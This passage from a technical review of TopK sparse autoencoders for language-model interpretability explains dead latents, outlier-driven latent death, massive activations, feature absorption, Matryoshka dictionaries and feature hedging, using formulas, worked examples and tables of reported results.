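6. Penalise each latent from step 3 whose score on the paraphrase does not exceed B by at least γ, average these penalties, and multiply by a weight λ:

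$$L_{rank} = \lambda \cdot \mathrm{mean}_i \, \max\big(0,\; \gamma - (s_i(x') - B)\big).$$

7. Update the autoencoder to reduce the sum of the two losses.

The main setting used R = 8, λ = 0.004, γ = 0.01 and τ = 1. Suppose instead that R = 2 and the competitors score 0.30 and 0.20, so B is about 0.25. A latent that was active on the source but scores 0.05 on the paraphrase gets a penalty of 0.01 − (0.05 − 0.25) = 0.21 before weighting. Gradient descent raises the latent's score on the paraphrase and lowers the competitors' scores. The penalty uses scores from before the selection step, so its gradient reaches latents that TopK left out, unlike the gradient of the reconstruction loss.

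The penalty depends on how a latent scores relative to its competitors and does not require a positive score. If B is −0.2, a latent scoring −0.1 satisfies the penalty but still has an activation of zero. The method therefore addresses outranking more directly than dropout caused by a non-positive score.

Huang and colleagues compared it with several alternatives, using five seeds each on 148 validation pairs. Paraphrase consistency rewards overlap between the full sets of latents active on the two texts. Contrastive alignment pulls the two texts' representations together. The global margin penalty widens the gap at the cutoff on all inputs.

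| Training method | Rare-latent sensitivity | Reconstruction error | Latents that ever fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.585 | 0.880 | 96.7% |
| Paraphrase consistency | 0.655 | 0.886 | 96.6% |
| Contrastive alignment | 0.505 | 0.881 | 96.8% |
| Global margin penalty | 0.428 | 3.584 | 73.2% |
| Pairwise rank stabilization | 0.707 | 0.888 | 96.7% |

Rank stabilization raised sensitivity by 12.3 points with almost no increase in reconstruction error, though the near-cutoff share stayed at about 54%. The global margin penalty halved that share to 26.8%, but it lowered sensitivity by 15.6 points, quadrupled the reconstruction error and left more than a quarter of the dictionary unused. Widening the gap at the cutoff was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for better sensitivity.

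Huang and colleagues chose λ and R on the validation pairs, so they retested the chosen setting on 1,712 pairs from 856 new texts. Sensitivity rose by 8.8 points, from 0.467 to 0.555, which is good evidence that the improvement carries over to new texts in GPT-2. All sixteen settings of λ and R also improved the validation score, by 4.9 to 12.3 points. They did not test paraphrase consistency on the new texts, so its disadvantage of about five points on the validation set is less certain.

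The results on the new texts also show how much the measure depends on the sample. The same unrepaired autoencoders scored 0.585 on one set of texts and 0.467 on the other, a difference almost as large as the validation gain. The reported error bars cover variation between training seeds but not between texts. The validation figure is based on only 918 cases in which a rare latent was active, or about six per pair.

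Most of the gain from rank stabilization seems to come from latents being active on more texts in general. Before stabilization, 69.0% of the rare latents active on a source text were also active on its paraphrase, compared with 45.2% for a control, the paraphrase of an unrelated text. Stabilization raised these figures to 75.5% and 50.7%. The gap between them, which measures how much a latent responds to the particular text, grew only from 23.8 to 24.8 points.

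The repair transferred poorly to other models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it raised rare-latent sensitivity from 0.929 to 0.946, though there was little room to improve. In Gemma-2-9B, with 65,536 latents and k = 64, sensitivity fell from 0.647 to 0.639. Huang and colleagues attribute the weak result to Gemma's less crowded cutoff, which has 18.6% of inputs near it. That fits their explanation, but the method still did not help a model in which about a third of rare activations disappeared when the sentence was paraphrased.

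### Rare latents, averaged vectors and wording

Most of the dictionary falls outside the "rare" group. With 12,288 latents and k = 128, about 11,890 latents fired at least once, but only 2,599 counted as rare. Huang and colleagues left out about 8,760 others that fired on less than 0.5% of inputs, because there were too few cases to measure. These are probably the specialised latents that people build wide dictionaries to find, and the study doesn't show whether they are more stable or less.

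The "rare" latents may also not be rare on the vectors used in the test. Latents that fire on at most 5% of inputs should not be active on 45% of unrelated texts. The discrepancy probably arose because Huang and colleagues counted firing rates on single tokens but measured sensitivity on averages of many tokens. A latent with a slightly positive score on nearly every token would seldom reach the top 128 on any one of them, but it could easily do so on the average.

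Training also does little to make the autoencoder represent averaged text well. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, trained BatchTopK autoencoders on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, using either single tokens or averages over passages. In a random sample of 1,000 latents from each, 17.2% of the token-trained latents represented a high-level concept, compared with 34.8% of the passage-trained ones. To test token-trained autoencoders on passages, they encoded each token and then averaged the activations. A paraphrase test that used the same order would match normal use of a TopK autoencoder and avoid the cancellation in the 40-token example.

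Some latents should drop out when the wording changes. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) estimated that 35% to 45% of latents in a public set of GPT-2 small autoencoders mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common two-token sequences. They also found that latents in wider dictionaries respond to fewer distinct tokens. In one of the paraphrases, "former secretary of state" becomes "ex-secretary of state". A latent for the word "former" should not activate there, but the test would count this as a failure. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and describe sensitivity as a reliability probe, not a measure of whether a latent has the correct meaning.

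Tian and colleagues found the opposite effects of sparsity and width, which may be partly due to how they treated wording. Their generated texts keep whatever the activating examples share, including a particular word, so a latent for "former" could pass their test. In JumpReLU autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity rose slightly with L0 and fell from 0.92–0.94 at 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 at a million. Both trends held after they adjusted for how often latents fire. Smaller autoencoders of seven types, including TopK, showed broadly the same pattern, with more noise. The two studies measure different things, because Tian and colleagues tested individual tokens and excluded latents that failed on shortened versions of their own examples. This evidence does not yet justify lowering k to protect rare latents, especially as other work suggests that researchers often set k too low.

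Rewording also deactivates latents in autoencoders without a fixed k. In a JumpReLU autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B, Huang and colleagues found that the drop rate fell from 61.8% for latents closest to their thresholds to 1.5% for those farthest above them. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested a smaller change, adding an adjective to a noun, as in "shovel" and "yellow shovel". In autoencoders without a fixed k, 20% to 60% of the latents active on the noun alone became inactive on the noun when the adjective was added. Many of the lost latents had been active at earlier layers of the model, and about 80% of these now had scores close to zero on the noun. Bolik and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to paraphrases. But no latent in these autoencoders could be displaced by a stronger one, so a TopK autoencoder would probably lose some latents under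 rewording even if k were large enough to keep every positive score.

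## Latents that are never selected

A latent that misses the cutoff on one input can still be active on the next. Some latents miss it on every input for millions of tokens, and researchers call these dead. If 70% of a 32,000-latent dictionary is dead, only 9,600 latents remain in use, and some of them may have to cover several features.

A dead latent gets no reconstruction gradient, so its directions stay the same while the active latents keep improving. It can become active again only if something else changes, such as the other latents' scores or the shared vector b. Even then it may not stay active. Adam, the usual optimiser, scales each update using running averages of past gradients, and these averages become outdated while a latent is inactive. Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues found in 2023 that when such a latent briefly activates, Adam can make an oversized update that leaves it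 inactive again.

A latent's decoder direction doesn't show whether the latent responds to its feature. In Bal's synthetic model, some latents matched a feature's direction almost perfectly but were never active when the feature was present. This happened for 17 of 22 matched features in a degraded autoencoder and 2 of 22 in a well-trained one. Bal attributes some of these failures to competition for the k active places. Others come from pairs of features with opposite directions, because a latent active only for positive scores cannot detect both.

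### The auxiliary loss

Gao and colleagues gave dead latents a separate task, which is to rebuild whatever error the selected latents leave behind. They flag a latent as dead once it has been inactive for 10 million tokens. On each input, they take the k_aux dead latents with the highest scores and decode them into an estimate ê of the error e:

$$e = x - \hat{x}, \qquad \hat{e} = W_{dec}\, z_{dead}, \qquad L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2$$

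Here z_dead contains the activations of those dead latents and zeros elsewhere. Typical settings are k_aux = 512 and α = 1/32. This auxiliary loss, called AuxK, adds only about 10% more computation because the encoder has already computed all the scores.

They also initialize each latent with its encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction. In autoencoders with about two million latents and k = 32, trained on GPT-2 small, up to 90% of latents died without either measure. They credit most of the improvement to the combination of the two. In their largest autoencoder, with 16 million latents, 7% were dead, or about 1.1 million.

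AuxK gives dead latents a gradient but doesn't reserve places for them among the k selected latents. In the worked example with k = 2, the remaining error was (0, 0, 0.8), and latent 3 pointed in that direction with a score of 0.8. If latent 3 were dead, its auxiliary reconstruction would equal the error and the auxiliary loss would be zero, but the latent would still miss the cutoff on that input. AuxK can therefore help a latent find a direction that gets it selected on some inputs, but it does not stop overshadowing on the others. Ayonrinde's Feature Choice autoencoders avoid dead latents by assigning places to every latent.

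### Revival takes longer when k is small

With 16,384 latents, TopK selects the average latent on one input in 64 at k = 256, but on only one in 1,024 at k = 16. A smaller k therefore gives each latent fewer chances to learn, even if selections are spread evenly.

MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained TopK autoencoders on GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model. Each input was a 512-entry vector describing one point on the model's global mesh. They tested five values of k from 16 to 256 and four dictionary sizes from 2,048 to 16,384, and all runs used AuxK. Autoencoders with a smaller k took much longer to revive their dead latents, especially in the larger dictionaries. The amount of data needed to activate 90% of latents followed roughly a power law in k, and some of the sparsest runs never reached 90%.

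At small k, a larger dictionary also had no measurable effect on reconstruction error. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest this may be because the extra latents stayed dead. They used one learning rate and one set of AuxK settings, and never repeated data, so better tuning or longer training might have revived more latents. Even so, their results show that the dead-latent rate can depend on k despite AuxK.

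### A large average activation decides the winners

In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou report that with identical training settings, almost no latents died on GPT-2, but 72% died on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. They traced most of the difference to the average activation vector, μ.

In some models, a few entries of the activation vector have large values that barely change between inputs. Before training, when the offsets are zero, latent i's score splits into two parts:

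$$s_i(x) = \underbrace{w_i \cdot \mu}_{\text{fixed shift}} + \underbrace{w_i \cdot (x - \mu)}_{\text{varying signal}}$$

where w_i is its encoder direction. Suppose one entry is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent with a weight of 0.01 on the large entry gets a shift of +10, and one with a weight of −0.01 gets −10. The rest of the input can rarely make up that difference. Nearly the same k latents then win on every input.

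The size of the problem depends on

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert},$$

where σ lists the standard deviation of each entry. Across randomly initialised latents, the shifts vary γ times as much as a typical latent's signal does.

A latent is dead by TopK if even its highest score over N test inputs stays below the cutoff. When γ is large, the cutoff is almost the same on every input, because the ranking depends mainly on the shifts. If the spread of the shifts is the unit of measurement, the cutoff is at t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n), where n is the number of latents and Φ is again the normal distribution function. The highest signal a latent can expect over N inputs is C/γ, with C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N). The latent therefore dies if

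$$\text{shift}_i < t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma},$$

and the expected share of dead latents is Φ(t_k − C/γ).

With 8,192 latents, γ = 10 and 100,000 test inputs, C is about 4.26, so the signal can add at most about 0.43 to a latent's shift. The formula then gives these death rates before training:

| k | Cutoff | Lowest shift that survives | Dead latents | Live latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.89 | 2.46 | 99.3% | about 60 |
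| 64 | 2.42 | 1.99 | 97.7% | about 190 |
| 256 | 1.86 | 1.44 | 92.5% | about 620 |

Raising k allows more latents to activate, but not those whose scores are never positive. ReLU would set these to zero even if k were as large as the dictionary. Setting the cutoff to zero in the same formula gives the share of such latents, which is about a third at γ = 10. The percentages in the table include them.

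The formula closely matched synthetic data when γ was above 3. Across 454 layers of language, vision, protein and genomic models, γ had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the rate of death by TopK and 0.82 with the rate of death by ReLU. These correlations depend on scaling each token's activation to the same size before measuring γ. Without that step, layers of the vision model DINOv3-7B with higher γ had fewer dead latents (correlation −0.61), because a few tokens with very large activations inflated σ.

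### Why training revives only some of them

In synthetic data with γ = 20, most latents that had positive scores but were not being selected on any input revived within about 200,000 training steps. The latents selected on every input first learn to reconstruct μ. Their activations then shrink, which lowers the cutoff and allows other latents to enter the top k.

Latents whose scores are always negative recover much more slowly. They can revive only if b moves towards μ, which removes the shift. When Simon, Adams and Zou froze b, these latents never revived. b moves slowly because its gradient doesn't grow with the size of the input, as the gradient for the encoder weights does, and because little error remains to push b in the right direction once the active latents can reconstruct μ themselves. At γ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% of latents were still dead after two million steps.

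AuxK does not speed this up. It applies ReLU to the dead latents' scores, so a latent with a negative score gets no gradient from the auxiliary loss either. The fall in activations that lowers the cutoff also tends to push some latents' scores below zero. At moderate γ, AuxK helps by keeping many of these scores positive, but it no longer did so at γ = 30.

Starting b at the mean removes the shift before training begins. On a middle layer of the protein model ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of ordinary training, about 25% with AuxK, and almost none with mean-centering. With k = 16, a centered dictionary of 2,048 latents also captured more biological concepts (100 of 187) than an uncentered one of 8,192 latents (73). GPT-2 and Pythia changed little, as expected from their low γ.

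The choice of centre can affect how many latents are dead at initialisation. On one layer of the vision model DINOv3-B, centering on the arithmetic mean raised the share of dead latents from 57.6% to 91.7%, because a few extreme tokens had pulled the mean away from typical activations. Centering on the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations, reduced the share to zero. Gao and colleagues already started b at the geometric median, but they did not measure how much this protected against dead latents.

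### When a few directions carry most of the variance

Mean-centering still left most latents dead for Evo1, a model of DNA sequences. With 8,192 latents and k = 64, it lowered the share of dead latents at initialisation from 96% to 73%, and about 58% were still dead after training. The remaining dead latents were all dead because TopK never selected them.

Principal component analysis ranks perpendicular directions by how much of the variance each accounts for, and the top 4 of 4,096 account for 99% of the variance in Evo1's activations. A latent's score can vary widely only if its encoder direction lines up with one of those four.

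The extreme case is when activations vary along a single direction. Each latent's score is then a fixed weight times t, the activation's coordinate along that direction. TopK selects the 64 latents with the largest positive weights when t is positive and the 64 with the most negative weights when t is negative, so at most 128 of the 8,192 latents can ever be active. Most latents have positive scores on about half of all inputs but never rank in the top 64.

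Evo1 is less extreme because other directions sometimes determine which latents are selected. At initialisation, after centering, the median score variance of the live latents was 2.9 times that of the dead ones.

Simon, Adams and Zou tested several ways of evening out the competition:

| Treatment of Evo1's activations | Dead at initialisation |
|---|---|
| None | 96% |
| Mean-centering | 73% |
| Scaling each entry to the same variance | 49% |
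| PCA whitening | 0% |

PCA whitening rotates the data to align with its principal components, then scales every component to the same variance. Scaling the original entries worked less well because it left them correlated. Partial whitening, which raises each component's variance to the power 1 − α, also eliminated dead latents. Their number fell steadily as α rose and reached zero by about α = 0.6.

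These figures are for autoencoders before training. Whitening also gives directions that barely vary in the original data the same weight in the reconstruction loss as the dominant ones, so the autoencoder has to use latents for these minor directions. Active Subspace Initialization leaves the data unchanged and instead starts the latents in the high-variance directions. On Evo1, it left few dead latents only when all latents started in one or two dimensions, which makes a large dictionary pointless.

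Four other models, three of proteins and one of images, had 21% to 26% dead latents in an early layer after centering. In all the language models in the comparison, the share of dead latents at initialisation fell to zero, even in their worst layers.

### One dominant direction in language models

Latents that stay alive may still divide up the activation poorly. In many language models, a few tokens, often including the first in the text, have extremely large values in a few entries of the activation vector. Researchers call these massive activations. Subtracting the mean does not remove them, because most tokens don't have them.

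Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten language models, mostly with TopK autoencoders and k = 64. In the middle layers, the first principal component alone carried 70% to 99.9% of the variance. An autoencoder can therefore get an excellent reconstruction score by rebuilding that one direction. If w_1 is its share of the variance, and U is the share of variance that a reconstruction fails to explain, then

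$$U_{total} = w_1 U_{first} + (1 - w_1) U_{rest}.$$

If the first component carries 97% of the variance and the autoencoder reconstructs it perfectly but fails to explain a third of the remaining variance, only 1% of the total variance is unexplained. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

The dominant direction also distorts measures of which latents matter. Delisle and Tan set each latent's activation to zero and ranked the latents by how much this worsened the model's predictions. They then searched autoencoders trained from other random starting points for matching latents, meaning those whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 top-ranked latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

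For example, suppose the input is (60, 0), with the first axis as the dominant direction. Two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) can reconstruct it exactly if each has an activation of 50, because their second coordinates cancel. Removing one latent leaves (30, −40), with a large error on the second axis, where the input is zero. Both latents therefore look very important, although another training run could use a different pair, or a single latent with direction (1, 0). In four models, removing only the part of a latent's contribution outside the first component caused 88% to 100% of the average damage from removing the whole latent. This is consistent with removal breaking a cancellation.

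A TopK loss has no reason to prefer the single latent as long as both solutions fit within k. An L1 penalty does, because the single latent needs a total activation of 60 and the pair needs 100. The share of the 50 most important latents that reappeared in other runs differed accordingly:

| Model | Variance in first component | TopK | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6.0% | 97.0% |
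| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 56.0% | 97.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 10.0% | 98.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 80.5% | 97.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 90.0% | 95.0% |

Adding a small L1 penalty to TopK on GPT-2 raised the share from 6.4% to 94.9% but barely changed sparsity or reconstruction. The two-latent example does not fully explain this result. The number of latents partly aligned with the first component rose from 65 to 1,307, so the penalty made the solution more repeatable without concentrating it in a single latent.

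The dominant direction also takes up slots among the k active latents. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active latents were at least slightly aligned with the first component (a cosine of 0.1 or more). This leaves almost no slots for anything else those tokens represent.

As a remedy, Delisle and Tan subtract the first component from the centred activation, train the autoencoder on what remains, and add the component back to the output. In the affected models, 4% to 39.5% of top latents reappeared before this change and 73% to 99.5% after it. The two Gemma models changed much less. The error outside the first component fell by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models. Part of this gain comes from carrying one extra number per token. When they lowered k to 63 to compensate, 68% to 80% of the gain remained in three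 models and almost all of it in Qwen. About 84% of GPT-2's improvement came on ordinary tokens, so the places freed on extreme tokens cannot be the main direct cause.

Some autoencoders need no bypass. In the final layer of Pythia-1.4B, the first component carries only 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top latents already reappeared in other runs. Scaling each token's activation to the same length, as Gao and colleagues do, also removes most of the distortion. For their GPT-2 dictionary, the ratio of the unexplained share outside the first component to the total unexplained share was 10.9 on the original activations and 1.03 on the scaled ones. Researchers with an existing dictionary can instead exclude latents aligned with the first component from the importance ranking, which requires no retraining. The 50 most important remaining latents then reappeared 77.5% to 96% of the time.

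The bypass has much less effect on the rest of the dictionary. Across all live latents, the share that reappeared in another run stayed between 44% and 68%. The performance of classifiers using 20 latents to detect sentiment, topic or emotion changed by less than one percentage point on average in every model.

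## When a specific latent silences a general one

A latent for "animal" can be inactive on a sentence about elephants even when k is large enough to include it. This happens when the "elephant" latent has absorbed the animal direction during training, so the general latent has nothing left to add. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*.

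### How absorption saves a place

Let P be the direction of the general feature "animal" and C the direction of the specific feature "elephant". Both have length 1 and they are perpendicular. C occurs only together with P, so an input about another animal is P and an input about an elephant is P + C. Two different dictionaries rebuild both inputs perfectly:

| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction | Activation on P | Activation on P + C |
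|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate: animal | P | P | 1 | 1 |
| Separate: elephant | C | C | 0 | 1 |
| Absorbing: animal | P − C | P | 1 | 0 |
| Absorbing: elephant | √2 C | (P + C)/√2 | 0 | √2 |

The separate dictionary uses two active latents to represent an elephant, while the absorbing dictionary uses only one. The absorbing dictionary can then use the freed slot for another feature of the input, which lowers the reconstruction error. The TopK loss therefore favours the absorbing dictionary whenever k is too small to cover all the input's features, even though the loss has no sparsity term.

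Unlike an overshadowed latent, the "animal" latent in the absorbing dictionary would stay inactive on elephants if k were raised after training, because its score there is 1 − 1 = 0. A researcher who finds a general latent unexpectedly inactive can therefore check its score, then whether the decoder direction of an active, more specific latent contains the general latent's direction.

Chanin and colleagues prove that an L1 penalty favours absorption. They let δ run from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), with P − δC as the encoder direction of the general latent and C + δP as the decoder direction of the specific one. Reconstruction is perfect for every δ. If p₁ is the probability of P alone and p₂ the probability of P + C, the average sum of the activations is

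$$p_1 + p_2(2 - \delta),$$

so each small step towards absorption lowers the penalty.

TopK offers no such gradual reward, because the general latent stays active on elephants until δ reaches 1. But overshadowing could lead to the same result. Suppose stronger latents push the "animal" latent out of the top k on an elephant input, while the "elephant" latent stays in. The reconstruction error then contains P, so gradient descent tilts the "elephant" decoder direction towards P. No other input tilts the direction back, because elephants never occur without the "animal" feature. This mechanism is inferred from the gradients, and the experiments show only the result of training.

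### A test with a limited budget

The appendix to *A is for Absorption* describes a BatchTopK experiment with 12 perpendicular features, all of strength 1. The general feature appears in 40% of inputs. The specific feature appears only with the general one, in 60% of those inputs (24% of all inputs). The other ten features are independent, and each appears in 15% of inputs. After training, the specific latent's decoder included the general feature's direction, and the general latent's encoder had a negative component along the specific feature's direction, as in the lower half of the table.

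The appendix text gives k = 2 and the figure caption gives k = 12, but the value must be 2. An average input contains 10 × 0.15 + 0.40 + 0.24 = 2.14 features, and with one latent per feature, k = 12 would keep every latent, so the latents would not compete.

The arithmetic also explains why absorption improved reconstruction. Separate latents need 2.14 places on average, slightly more than k allows. Absorption saves one place on 24% of inputs, which lowers the average to 1.90. With a k of 3, for example, either dictionary could have reconstructed everything, and reconstruction error would not have favoured absorption. Chanin and colleagues did not report a run at a higher k. In a language model, every k in common use leaves some error, so saving a place always has some value.

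Absorption is often partial. In experiments with an L1 penalty where the general feature's strength varied slightly, its latent stayed weakly active alongside the specific one, with an activation of 0.22 when the true strength was 1. The latent switched off completely when the true strength fell to 0.75. Absorption can also occur when the specific feature sometimes appears without the general one. When this happened in 5% of the specific feature's appearances, the general latent's activation still fell to 0.67 on inputs that contained both.

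A limit on active latents can also remove the specific latents instead. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the word "absorption" for this different outcome, in which one shared latent stands in for a whole family. Suppose m members of a family are present together, and each adds the shared direction plus a part of its own with length α. One latent per member rebuilds the input exactly, while a single shared latent leaves a squared error of α²m. If every active latent costs λ, the shared latent is cheaper once

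$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 m}{m-1}.$$

TopK limits the number of active latents to k and doesn't penalize each one, so the formula applies only by analogy. In synthetic data, trained TopK autoencoders still switched at a k within one of the predicted value in 12 of 16 settings.

### Finding absorption in a language model

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption with a spelling task because the correct answer is known for every token. They asked Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of a word and examined the activations on that word with autoencoders from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection. In one layer-3 autoencoder with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1). But it did not activate on "short", although a latent for that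 specific word did.

The "short" latent's decoder direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction learned by a linear classifier, or probe. This was about a fifth of the main latent's cosine, but the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Setting it to zero strongly reduced the model's preference for the letter S. The effect was no longer significant when the researchers first removed the S direction from the latent, so the model was using the S information stored there. Gemma Scope autoencoders use JumpReLU thresholds, so no other latent could have outranked latent 6510.

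To measure this across many autoencoders, they proceeded as follows:

1. Train a linear probe on the activations for each first letter.
2. Find the main latent for the letter, or several if the letter is split between them (for example, upper and lower case).
3. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent.
4. Estimate how much each active latent contributes to the model's correct answer.
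5. Count an absorption if the most important latent has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than that of the next latent.

The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of tokens the probe gets right. It is probably too low, because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents share the general direction. The measure also stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has copied the spelling information to a later token.

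Every language-model autoencoder tested showed some absorption, including TopK autoencoders for Llama 3.2 1B. In Gemma Scope, the rate was higher in wider dictionaries and at lower L0. Both trends fit the mechanism, since a wide dictionary has more specific latents that can absorb a general direction, and a low L0 increases the benefit of using one fewer latent. At high L0, the letter latents missed fewer words but gave more false alarms. The best F1 scores came at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, though the best L0 differed between letters.

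*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) extended the measure to cover partial absorption, several absorbing latents and all layers, and applied it to more than 200 autoencoders of seven types. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) also concludes from the SAEBench results that a low L0 goes with high absorption. The benchmark still relies on first letters, where the general feature is present in every word of a known list. Absorption of vaguer concepts, such as deception, would be much harder to measure.

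### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training loss to protect general latents. They put the latents in a fixed order and chose several cut points. The latents up to each cut point form a prefix, a smaller dictionary nested in the larger ones like a Russian doll. Each prefix has to rebuild the input without help from later latents:

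$$\hat{x}_m = b + \sum_{i \le m} z_i d_i, \qquad L = \sum_{m \in M} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2 + \alpha L_{aux}.$$

Here M is the set of prefix sizes, including that of the full dictionary; z_i and d_i are the activation and decoder direction of latent i; and L_aux is the auxiliary loss for dead latents. BatchTopK selects latents only once, over the full dictionary, and each prefix then uses the selected latents it contains.

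Suppose the "animal" latent is in the first prefix and the "elephant" latent comes later. On an elephant input, the absorbing dictionary leaves "animal" silent, so the prefix reconstructs nothing and has an error of 2. With separate latents, the prefix recovers P and has an error of 1. The full dictionary has no error in either case. Absorption still uses one fewer active latent, but it adds 1 to the loss on every elephant input.

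The effect on Gemma 2 2B was large. Bussmann and colleagues used 65,536 latents and prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536, and compared the result with a standard BatchTopK autoencoder at an L0 of 40.

| At an L0 of 40 | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

For a smaller model trained on children's stories, a dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 latents had both a "Lily" latent and a general latent that still responded to the name.

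Matryoshka autoencoders also did better than BatchTopK at every L0 in sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents detect a labelled concept. The test covered 35 tasks on topics such as profession, sentiment and language. At low L0, Matryoshka autoencoders scored highest of all the designs compared. On models that play chess, they did no better than the others.

Nesting makes reconstruction slightly worse, and using five prefixes made training about 50% slower. Nesting may cause more trouble when L0 is very low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka autoencoders got much worse at very low L0 on synthetic data, apparently because of dead latents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting does not guarantee that the same useful latents reappear in other training runs or at other sparsity levels.

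### What happens when there are too few latents

A more basic objection is that the first prefix is a narrow autoencoder, and narrow autoencoders mix features. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studied the simplest case, a single latent for two features.

Suppose one animal input in five is about an elephant. If the latent's direction is exactly P, its reconstruction leaves out C on every elephant input, and the squared error averages 0.20 over all animal inputs. The direction with the lowest error is about P + 0.24C, which reduces the average to 0.15. The latent now adds a little C to every animal input's reconstruction, but the error on elephant inputs is smaller. Chanin and colleagues, who call this feature hedging, trained an autoencoder on data with these proportions and found that the latent's component along the specific feature was about a quarter of its component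 along the general one, in both the encoder and the decoder.

Hedging can occur even when neither feature implies the other. When two features were anti-correlated, the single latent included a negative component of the second. When they were independent, it represented the first feature correctly. Adding a second latent fixed the mixing for features that were merely correlated or anti-correlated, but for a general and a specific feature, it allows absorption to begin.

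| | Absorption | Hedging from too few latents |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Limit or penalty on active latents | Reconstruction error |
| Latents available | One for each feature | None for one of the features |
| Relation between features | One implies the other, at least usually | Any correlation |
| General latent's encoder | Gains a negative part of the specific feature | Gains a positive part of it |
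| Effect of a wider dictionary | Worse | Better |

To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and trained it further. They also continued training the original without new latents. If the old latents had been partly representing features that had no latent of their own, their decoder directions should shift along the directions of the new latents as the new latents begin to represent those features. The measure of hedging is this shift minus the shift along 64 random directions.

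In tests on Gemma 2 2B with widths from 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging was much stronger at 4,096 latents and below, but it was still present at 65,536. L0 mattered far less than width, although a very low L0 seemed to increase hedging in BatchTopK autoencoders. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that too low an L0 can itself mix features that are only weakly correlated. The first prefix in Bussmann and colleagues' Gemma autoencoder had 2,048 latents, which is within the range where hedging was strongest in separate autoencoders.

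### Can the two errors cancel?

Absorption and hedging push the general latent's encoder in opposite directions, so Chanin and colleagues tried to balance them by multiplying each prefix's loss by a coefficient β. Setting β to 0 for every prefix except the full dictionary gives an ordinary autoencoder, and setting every coefficient to 1 gives a standard Matryoshka autoencoder.

In a toy model with one general feature and three equally common specific ones, setting β = 0.25 for the inner prefix made the two errors almost cancel. They cancelled less well when the specific features accompanied the general one 2%, 20% and 50% of the time. Even at the best setting, β = 0.17, the general latent still absorbed a little of the rarest feature's cases and hedged towards the most common one. The single-latent calculation suggests that one coefficient cannot suit both, because the best amount of C to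 mix in rises from 0.02 when the specific feature is present 2% of the time to 0.62 when it is present half the time. Chanin and colleagues suggest learning a separate coefficient for each latent, but did not test this.

They also trained balanced autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B with k = 40 and five prefixes, using ten random seeds per setting. Each prefix's weight was a fixed fraction of the next larger one's. A fraction of about 0.75, which gives the smallest prefix 32% of the full dictionary's weight, kept absorption low and beat both the ordinary and the standard Matryoshka design on sparse probing, splitting, and targeted probe perturbation. This last test switches off the latents for one class and checks whether only that class's classifier gets worse. Larger fractions did better on a related test, spurious correlation removal, and the researchers could not explain the disagreement.

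Bussmann and colleagues had already given small prefixes less weight and found more absorption. But they weighted each prefix by the number of latents it adds, which for five prefixes comes to a fraction of about 0.5. The two results are compatible if a moderate reduction helps and a larger one lets absorption return.

Later work weakens part of this evidence. Bussmann and colleagues cited large gains on targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal as support for nesting. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that scores on both tests could fall as an autoencoder trained for longer, and advises against using either. Chanin did not examine the absorption measure, where the difference between 0.49 and 0.05 is unlikely to be noise.

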